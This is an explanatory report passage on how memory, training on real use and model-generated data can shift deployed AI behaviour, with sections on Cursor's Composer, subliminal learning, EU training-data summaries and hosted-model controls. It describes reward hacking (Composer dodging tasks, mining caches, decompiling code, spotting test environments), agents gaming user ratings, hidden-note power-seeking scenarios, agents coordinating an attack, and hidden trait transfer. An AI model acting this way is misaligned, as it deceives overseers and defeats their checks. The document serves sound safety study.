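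In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory belongs to one user's account or to one project, so a bad memory can affect that user's later sessions but not a stranger's. The companies also restrict what the software saves. Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user opts in, and never stores immigration status or financial account numbers. These rules protect privacy but would do little to stop the software from saving a note that the user dislikes warnings and wants quick answers, which could be more dangerous to remember.

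### Two arguments that memory can change a model's aims

Herd defines memory as learning during use that lasts beyond a single session, and expects agents to have it because they need it. A person who could learn nothing new might manage simple office work from written instructions. But almost every job has subtleties that workers pick up as they go, and an employer would have to write them all into the instructions. Agents without memory have the same weakness, so companies have a strong reason to give them memory.

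Herd then argues that memory can change a model's effective alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intended, even if its basic values stay the same. People pursue their values according to what they believe. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about anything new. Similarly, a model trained to be honest and helpful to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then apply the same commitment to a different group.

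A developer could try to let an agent store useful facts while blocking beliefs that shift its values. Herd doubts that anyone can separate the two neatly, because a memory is useful only if it changes what the agent does. While doing its work, an agent could learn something harmless, such as where to file a report, but it could also learn something harmful, such as how to avoid a supervisor's attention.

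Herd had little evidence at the time. Some users had reported that ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and others speculated that its memory feature was responsible. Herd had not looked into these reports closely. Models that talked to each other at length made similar statements with only a long transcript, so persistent memory might not be necessary to produce them. Herd also thought an agent that reflected on its own values could become more consistent, which could be good or bad. Herd suggested testing agents with the memory systems that already existed.

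Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (May 2025) extends the idea from one agent to many. It describes a hypothetical model that, in a few situations, objects to how its company treats AI systems. The model usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it writes a note, in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies of itself more concerned about AI welfare. Over time, this concern could become strong enough to motivate the model to take power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting its successors' training data.

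This could happen even if very few sessions have dangerous aims. Unlike most dispositions, a wish for long-term influence gives a model a particular reason to influence later sessions, so a model that has the wish in one session is especially likely to write it down for the next. Tests before release could miss the problem because the model rarely or never has the wish at that point. Redwood adds that a tester might be able to invent a memory as large as the one the model will use, but could not reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes survive.

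Redwood called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. It also said that no leading company had mentioned this kind of danger in its safety policies or research. Anthropic has since mentioned it in the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier.

The two arguments apply to different systems. Herd's argument requires only one agent with its own memory, so it applies directly to ChatGPT and Claude. Redwood's requires a memory that many sessions share, but those products prevent this by keeping accounts separate. Inside a company, though, many agents may work on the same code and read the same message channels, and Redwood counts the code and channels as long-term memory too.

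### Experiments with accumulated memory

The clearest support for Herd comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies, on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. Before it had any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests for harmful code in the RedCode-Gen collection. It then went through three rounds of a standard set of software bugs, saving strategies along the way. With those strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests. It produced the harmful result on 20.6%, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

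The weights were the same throughout, and the strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing. But the experiment compares an agent that has a memory with one that has none, so it doesn't show which feature of the memory was responsible. A long passage of coding advice from any source might weaken refusals just as much. A test with equally long advice that the agent had not written would help settle this. Either way, tests of the agent without memory would have badly misled a company that deployed it with memory.

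Shao and colleagues also studied agents that remember how people rated them. They tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the test measures how models respond to a misleading record but not how often one would arise.

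In a smaller test, the researchers let a record build up by itself. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, another Alibaba model, served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and after that it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. With only ten questions at each check, a few answers could swing the result, so the exact shape of the curve means little. But the test shows how one event can change an agent with frozen weights, and a check at round 40 would have found nothing wrong. *The Memory Trap*, described earlier, found that permission to skip confirmation could spread in a similar way.

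*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. Some tasks were questions about subjects such as health or finance. Others were workflows, in which the agent used tools such as email and its memory contained records of earlier jobs done carelessly. Each test had three rounds, and the agent's answers went back into its memory after each round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

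With biased feedback, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 75% in the first round to 88% in the third. (The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round, but the results in its main table average about 75%.) Without biased feedback, the share rose from 76% to 80%. These shares are high partly because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it merely failed to warn about the risk.

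A comparison with models that had no memory casts doubt on whether the increase between rounds is drift. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without biased feedback.

| Model and task | Round 1, no memory | Round 1, memory | Round 3, no memory | Round 3, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27.3 | 67.0 | 21.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 50.5 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 89.8 |
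| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 42.6 | 84.2 | 64.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, workflows | 78.3 | 77.1 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, workflows | 77.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 84.3 |

The misleading memories did a lot of harm on the questions, but on the workflows the models did about as badly without any memory, so memory can't explain the failures there. The Qwen models also got worse between the first and third rounds without memory, which suggests that the later tasks were harder. Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the risk comes from memory and not from what the models know therefore holds only for the questions. A fairer way to measure drift is to compare the runs with and without biased feedback, because both used the same tasks. By the third round the difference was about eight percentage points, a real effect but much smaller than the rise over three rounds suggests.

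Memory can also make a model safer. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoSafe, a system whose memory starts empty. After each answer, the model writes a general lesson about safety from the exchange, and the software stores it with numbers that represent the content of the request. For each new request, the software adds the lessons from the most similar earlier requests to the prompt. Nobody tells the model whether its earlier answers were right.

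The researchers tested EchoSafe on three small models that handle both images and text. Their benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that closely resembles it, such as a question about evading taxes and another about reducing them legally. If a model refuses a share $R$ of the harmful requests and answers a share $A$ of the harmless ones, its score is

$$\frac{2RA}{R + A},$$

so a model that refuses everything scores zero, as does a model that answers everything. For Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model, the average score across six subjects was about 34% without any defence, 71% with the best earlier method and 87.9% with EchoSafe. Lessons from one subject even helped with others. When the memory carried over from subject to subject instead of starting empty each time, scores improved by up to 5.2 points.

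EchoSafe also made the model more cautious with harmless requests. On the chat questions in a separate benchmark, the share of unsafe cases the same model handled correctly rose from 14% to 82%, but its success on safe ones fell from 97% to 66%. On instructions for an embodied assistant, such as a robot, its success on safe cases fell from 100% to 39%. So EchoSafe, too, became a different system from the one that started, and tests of the original model would have underestimated how often it turns away legitimate requests.

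SE-Agent and EchoSafe ran on different models and faced different tests, so they can only be compared loosely. The comparison still suggests that whether an agent comes to refuse more or less depends on what its memory keeps. SE-Agent, which kept what had solved coding problems, refused less, while EchoSafe, which kept lessons about safety, refused more. Commercial products mostly keep what will make the assistant useful and agreeable to the user, such as preferences and working habits. These memories are closer to the customer-service agent's record of ratings than to EchoSafe's lessons, though the companies can check their effect, and Anthropic says it evaluates memory.

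None of these experiments tested the agent-to-agent spread that worries Redwood. The nearest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to try to understand how the test they were taking was scored, so they were spreading an approach to a task, not lasting values like those in Redwood's example. Still, the incident shows that agents in supposedly isolated sessions can communicate. It also counts against the assumption in Anthropic's risk report that somebody would probably notice a goal that reached hundreds of sessions over a few days. OpenAI says the attack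 ran from 11 to 13 July and that it found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

### Reading, editing and deleting memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents offers a reply to these worries. Their agents store beliefs and goals in ordinary words, so a person can open the memory, see what the agent is working towards and change it. The memories in ChatGPT, Claude and the experiments above all take this form. (Retrieval software often uses lists of numbers to find the right passage, as EchoSafe does, but what it then gives the model is text.)

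Frozen weights make the reply stronger, because if all the drift is in the memory, deleting the memory restores exactly the system that the developer tested. In the test with hand-written records, models that gave dangerous answers with a memory gave none without it. Redwood therefore suggests that companies delete long-term memory periodically, divide it into several independent banks, or run some instances without any. A company could also have a copy of the model without memory monitor the one that has it, so that a bad idea in the notes would not influence both. However, this copy might miss a bad action because it doesn't know the background. Deleting the memory also removes everything useful that the agent has learned, which for the agent in *Learning on the Job* would include the gains described earlier.

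Correcting a memory keeps more of its value than deleting it. Shao and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, instructing the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules. SE-Agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Xie and colleagues gave their models a tool for rewriting misleading entries. On the question tasks, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in the first round from 67% to 19%, although the models could also search the web, which may explain some of the improvement. On the workflow tasks, the drop was smaller, from 74.7% to 54.2%. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading entries in later rounds.

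People can also correct memories, but only those they can see. OpenAI states that the summary it shows to ChatGPT users may not include every detail that ChatGPT can draw on from memory. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but leaves the source in place. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. Anthropic lets each user read, edit and delete every topic that Claude has saved. In companies, though, the account owner can't view employees' individual memories, and the system doesn't log the changes that employees make to them. This protects employees' privacy, but only the user can notice that the memory has gone wrong.

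A user may not notice a problem even with the whole memory on the screen. The customer-service agent's record would have contained an entry about a refund and a high rating, both of which happened. A person who checked the record for errors would have found none, because the harm came from the conclusion the model drew from it. Finding that kind of problem requires testing how the model behaves with the memory in place. Redwood suggests repeating safety tests throughout a model's use, but this takes substantial resources and competes with work on the next model. The task would be much bigger for a consumer product, where every user has a different memory and a company could test only a sample.

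Deliberate concealment would be harder to catch. Redwood thinks that a model could pass on a harmful goal through text that looks innocent. So far there is no evidence that models do this in their memories, and the agents in the experiments above drifted by accident, in notes that anyone could read.

Most of this reply would not apply to opaque memory. A developer could let a model store its internal numbers instead of words, and Redwood warns that developers who insist on text might fall behind competitors who don't. Nobody could read such a memory or find and correct individual entries, and hidden reasoning could build up in it without a fixed limit, as the analysis of serial depth showed. The developer could still erase the whole memory, but would have to decide when to do so from the model's behaviour alone, and might act only after the harm was done.

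ChatGPT and Claude stopped being stateless without any change in how they are trained. Their makers added software that saves text and puts it back into later conversations, because users wanted it. The companies can still offer stateless sessions, and both have a mode for single conversations that neither use memory nor add to it. Memory is harder to undo once its contents reach the weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that it may use what people provide to ChatGPT, including memories, to improve its models, unless they opt out or have a business account. If a model learns something from a memory during training, deleting the saved memory will not remove it from the model.

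## Cursor's models and training data that users and agents generate

A developer can audit a fixed collection of text before training a model on it. Software can search every document for a phrase, a name or a web address. Developers filter out dangerous knowledge by scoring each document with a classifier, a smaller model that recognises one kind of content, and deleting the documents that score too high. If an author later asks whether a particular book was in the collection, the developer can look it up. The developer can also publish a list of the main sources.

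Choosing training data has never meant reading all of it. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250,000 working years to read ten trillion tokens. Filtering software finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it usually judges one document at a time, while a model learns from all of them together. A company that builds on someone else's open weights has even less control. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Moonshot therefore chose most of the text that Composer 2.5 learned from.

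Still, a fixed collection exists before training starts and stays the same while the auditor works, and its authors weren't trying to score well in training. When a model learns from its own work, it produces the data during training, the next version produces different data, and whatever scores well becomes more common. Cursor has published an unusual amount about training on such data, so its models are a good place to see what an auditor would face.

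### Accepted and rejected suggestions in Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and if its guess is good enough, it shows a suggestion that the user can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on whether users accept or ignore its suggestions.

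Jain illustrates the scoring with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. A model that maximises its reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%, so it doesn't need a separate filter for bad suggestions. An early version of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently had such a filter, which scored each situation on 11 features and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size.

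Training then uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. In Jain's notation, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s,a)\right],$$

where $J$ is the average reward. In words, training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, or less likely if the reward was negative. The average has to cover actions that the current model took. After an update, the old records describe a model that no longer exists, and the only way to get fresh ones is to give the new version to users. Frequent releases are therefore part of the training method. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step,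 and in two hours Tab handles about 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to dismiss far fewer, which is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate. The rule rewards exactly this outcome, but it has no term for whether the accepted code was correct or secure.

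GitHub had a related problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters the user keeps.

### What the scoring taught Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps. Its main training takes place in simulated coding projects, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains the agent on real use. Cursor records how users respond to the agent and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, runs tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases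 it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor used data it already had to improve Composer 1.5, and compared versions by giving different ones to different users. The gains were modest. Users of the improved version kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and waited 10.3% less time.

The scoring also taught Composer two unwanted habits. One was making an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at the task, because Cursor at first threw out any example containing such a call. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at a hard task one time in five. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at that kind of task less likely. Invalid calls never enter the training data, so they aren't penalised and become a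 larger share of the model's behaviour. This can happen without any intention to cheat, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as something Composer figured out. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so that part could not penalize it for an edit it didn't make, and Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Any one of those questions might have been sensible, and Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, and without a correction the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward rule.

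Tab's reward rule also gives zero for making no suggestion. This is deliberate, because suggesting nothing is often the best thing Tab can do. But for an agent that is supposed to complete a task, a zero reward for doing nothing became a way to avoid the task without penalty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk when a model trains on real use but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each attempted hack works as a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that users can see, as both of Composer's habits were, but much less so for faults that users like. Someone who wants a feature quickly may be pleased with code that skips a security check and may keep it, which would count as success. Cursor's argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and even then the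 reward would leave out the interests of everyone else.

Cursor still decides what earns a reward, which examples to throw away and whether to release a version. But it no longer chooses the training text, and training continues after customers receive the model, so the reassurance about controlled training data is much weaker for Composer. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would mean more models to check. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, giving it access to what it calls the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit the method.

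### A million runs, and what an auditor can inspect

If a company trains an agent on a million runs of 50,000 tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours per run and about 1,250 working years for the whole set. A pretraining collection would take far longer to read, but the agent's next version will produce a different million runs within days or weeks.

Reading a sample of runs helps find common faults but, like a limited number of test sessions, tends to miss rare ones. Three hundred runs chosen at random would take a person about four and a half months to read, and would have about a 3% chance of including a habit that appears in one run out of 10,000. A habit that rare might stay unimportant in a fixed collection, but in reinforcement learning a rare habit that scores well gets more common with every update, so the sample represents the model's behavior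 only at the time the auditor drew it.

It makes more sense to inspect what produces the runs. The scoring rule is a program of manageable length, and a person can read all of it and ask which behaviour it rewards too generously. The same goes for the other parts of the process that shape the model:

| What to inspect | What an auditor would look for | Faults that Cursor reported |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, meaning the tasks and the computer on which the agent works | Ways to get the answer without doing the work | Leftover files that gave away deleted code |
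| Scoring rule | Behaviour that scores better than it deserves | No cost for broken tool calls or for questions in place of edits |
| Release test | Changes that would pass unnoticed | None |

The faults in the environment appeared in the training of Composer 2.5, which Cursor introduced in May 2026 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to restore it so that the program's tests pass again. Composer once found a cache left by a Python code checker, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a Java program, to reconstruct an interface that it was supposed to work out for itself.

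Such faults are hard to rule out in advance. Cursor selects and creates harder tasks as training goes on, because the model begins to solve most of the old ones. An agent's deletions can leave traces that no person chose to leave, and a more capable model finds more of them. Agents also produce part of the environment, though it is smaller than the collection of runs.

A release test has a different weakness, because it checks only the current version and only for what its designers thought of. A new version of Composer can arrive every five hours, or about 100 versions in three weeks. If each version were 0.2 percentage points more likely than the last to disable a failing test instead of fixing the code, comparing it with the previous version would barely show the change, but after three weeks the rate would have risen by 20 points. Also comparing every version with one fixed reference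 would catch that increase.

The tests also take place in artificial settings. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that in a fake one it tries tricks that might earn more reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor tries to reduce the difference between training and real use by training the model in the same software that customers use. But a model that can recognise a training exercise may also recognise a release test, which would make a good result weaker evidence of how the model will behave for customers.

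### Automated review of training runs

Another language model can read all of the million runs, which would be unaffordable with human readers. At the price Cursor charges customers for Composer 2.5, $0.50 per million input tokens, reading their 50 billion tokens once would cost about $25,000, a small expense for a company that trains its own models.

Cursor reports that it found and diagnosed Composer 2.5's workarounds with "agentic monitoring tools", which are agents that examine the training runs. This is evidence that automated review can find technically intricate cheating. However, decompiling bytecode leaves an obvious trail of commands, and Cursor doesn't estimate how much its tools missed.

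When cheating is rare, even an accurate reviewer can flag mostly honest runs. If the agent cheats in 1,000 of the million runs, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, it would flag about 10,900 runs. Only 900 of them, or one in twelve, would contain cheating. Reading all the flagged runs in full would take a person nearly 14 years. A company would need the reviewer to point to the suspicious passage, or a second automated check before a person looked.

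Some faults don't show in any single run. A reviewer that read Composer's clarifying questions one at a time could have approved every one, and the fault appeared in the overall rate of edits. Good monitoring therefore has to count things across runs as well as judge each one. If a company simply gives a low score to every run the reviewer flags, it trains the model to avoid being flagged, which may or may not stop the cheating. Cursor reportedly fixed Composer's two habits by changing the scoring rule that had caused them, which avoids this problem.

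All these methods depend on a harmful tendency leaving some trace in what the model writes. Experiments on an effect called subliminal learning show that a tendency can pass from one model to another without leaving such a trace.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it do something unrelated, such as continue the sequence 845, 778, 982. They removed anything that referred to the animal from its output and trained another model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model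 from Alibaba.

It depended on a shared origin. The preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why the base would matter. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the base model, from which the student starts, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the new preference. On any piece of text, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the table $J$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this goes in the same direction as the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

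$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student towards the teacher in general, which can include its preferences about animals. If the student and teacher have different base models, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to $\delta$, and this guarantee no longer applies.

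Later work partly supports the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen, in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched much more thoroughly, using small models and many training settings, and found some transfer. The table gives the share of runs in which the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the typical rise in those runs.

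| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
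| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is rarer and much weaker without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, so they probably overstate the effect in a normal training run.

Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next word. Although they removed every passage that mentioned the animal or related words, the student learned the teacher's preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from different families. When the teacher and student were the same size, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The student learned the preference from the teacher's probabilities, partly those for the animal names themselves,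 so reading the text would not have revealed it. Cursor uses a related method for Composer 2.5. It inserts a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, such as a reminder of the available tools, and trains the agent to match the probabilities that the same model produces when given the hint. An auditor could read the hints, which is more useful here than reading the runs.

A fondness for cats is harmless, and for a while it was unclear whether anything more serious could pass in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested three harder cases with teachers and students from the same base:

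- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, against 95.2% for the teacher.
- **A hidden trigger.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's.
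- **A tendency to cheat.** The teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students that learned from the numbers of an ordinary teacher cheated in at most 7.3%.

The chess result is the most worrying for a company that trains on model output. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. In another experiment, a student could learn an arbitrary mathematical function from such probabilities but not from the teacher's text. Ordinary stored transcripts may therefore carry less than these figures suggest, though the letter-counting student learned from plain text.

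Other researchers doubt how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights alone. That would be reassuring for companies that update all the weights, as Cursor does, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained every weight of a small model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) is more reassuring about what happens over many generations of models. It tested seven traits as each student became the next teacher, and they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait got stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer would probably notice.

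A company might find that one version of its agent cheats, delete every run in which it cheated, go back to an earlier checkpoint, and retrain on the remaining honest runs. The experiments suggest that the new version could still pick up some of the tendency to cheat, because the discarded version wrote the data and both versions come from the same base. Throwing out everything the discarded version produced would be safer, but it would lose a lot of useful data. The company can do this only if it has recorded which version wrote each run.

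Detection may improve. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduces the effect in eight new kinds of task and presents a method, called STIFLE, that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance on the task. The traits in those experiments were again preferences for animals, and a company would find it harder to detect a trait it hadn't thought to look for.

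### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form and its purpose, which is mainly to help people exercise their rights over copyrighted work and personal data used in training. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

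The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training. Providers must list the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the websites they copied from, measured by the amount of content, but they don't have to reveal the exact mix. They report the size of the text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. They don't have to report input a model receives while in use, such as documents it looks up, unless the model "actively learns from this input data".

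That wording fits training like Composer's well. A provider that trains on its users' interactions has to say so, name in general terms the products that collected the data, and state the kind of data, such as text or images. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider doesn't have to disclose personal information. The form also includes a question on whether a model continues training on new data after its latest collection date. Customer data that a company uses to adapt a model for specific purposes is exempt, so a version of Composer tuned to one organisation might fall outside this part. A company that modifies someone else's model, if it counts as a provider, reports only the data it added and names the model it started from.

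The form is less clear about data that a model generates for itself. Its section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", such as AI feedback in reinforcement learning. If an agent trains on its own attempts at coding tasks and a program checks the results, no other model is involved, so the section, read literally, doesn't cover those attempts. They could go under "other sources", which asks for a short description of any data that fits nowhere else. A careful provider would probably mention them there, but a reluctant one could argue that only the tasks count as data.

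The subliminal learning experiments show that it matters which model produced the training data. The form requires providers to name the other models whose output they trained on, and to describe any that aren't on the market, including their own. That could alert a reader to a shared base model, but it wouldn't reveal that a particular version had a fault. The form also has no place for the scoring rule, the environment or the release test.

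Providers must update the summary every six months, or earlier if new data changes it materially. At one version every five hours, a company could release more than 850 versions between scheduled updates. One summary might accurately cover all of them, since "text from interactions with our coding agent" would describe the data for each.

In an exhaustive search, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, with none from many of the major providers. When enforcement began on 2 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries, many of them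 vague or incomplete. Providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to the 24th.) Some went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary. Others concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluation, and how companies monitor models once they are in use. The AI Office could use the second kind of request to ask for a scoring rule or the results of a release test, which a company might refuse to publish but could share in confidence.

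## Withdrawing and rolling back a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can replace a faulty version for every customer within a day or so, because customers never had a copy. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to write to the owners and hope they bring their cars in. Hosting does little to prevent faults, so it is reassuring only if the developer notices a fault quickly and can replace every copy that matters.

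### What the host controls

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's software, so the developer can log and filter requests, limit who may send them, change the model for everyone, and withdraw it.

Logs let the company work out what happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a costly change in its dealings with customers.

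Filtering relies on classifiers, like those that screen training data. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could serve attack or defence. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that someone who finds a jailbreak, or a way past the classifiers, may get help only with requests within that margin. The margin also stops some people from getting help with ordinary requests, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

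A company can also offer its riskiest models only to customers it has vetted. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

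The host can use these powers without telling anyone. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the test report that Anthropic published with Fable 5. If a customer asked for help with building leading AI models, the service would make Fable 5 less effective without refusing or switching to another model. It could do this, for example, by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal state to steer its behaviour, or attaching a small add-on to the weights. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of developers. Ready objected that a customer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model was confused or the company had weakened it. Anthropic kept the restriction, but *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the company apologised within two days, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to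 notify users whenever an older model handled a request instead.

A hosted model is the same for every customer only as long as the host chooses to keep it that way. Outside testers reach the model through the same servers and can't be sure that other customers get the version they tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

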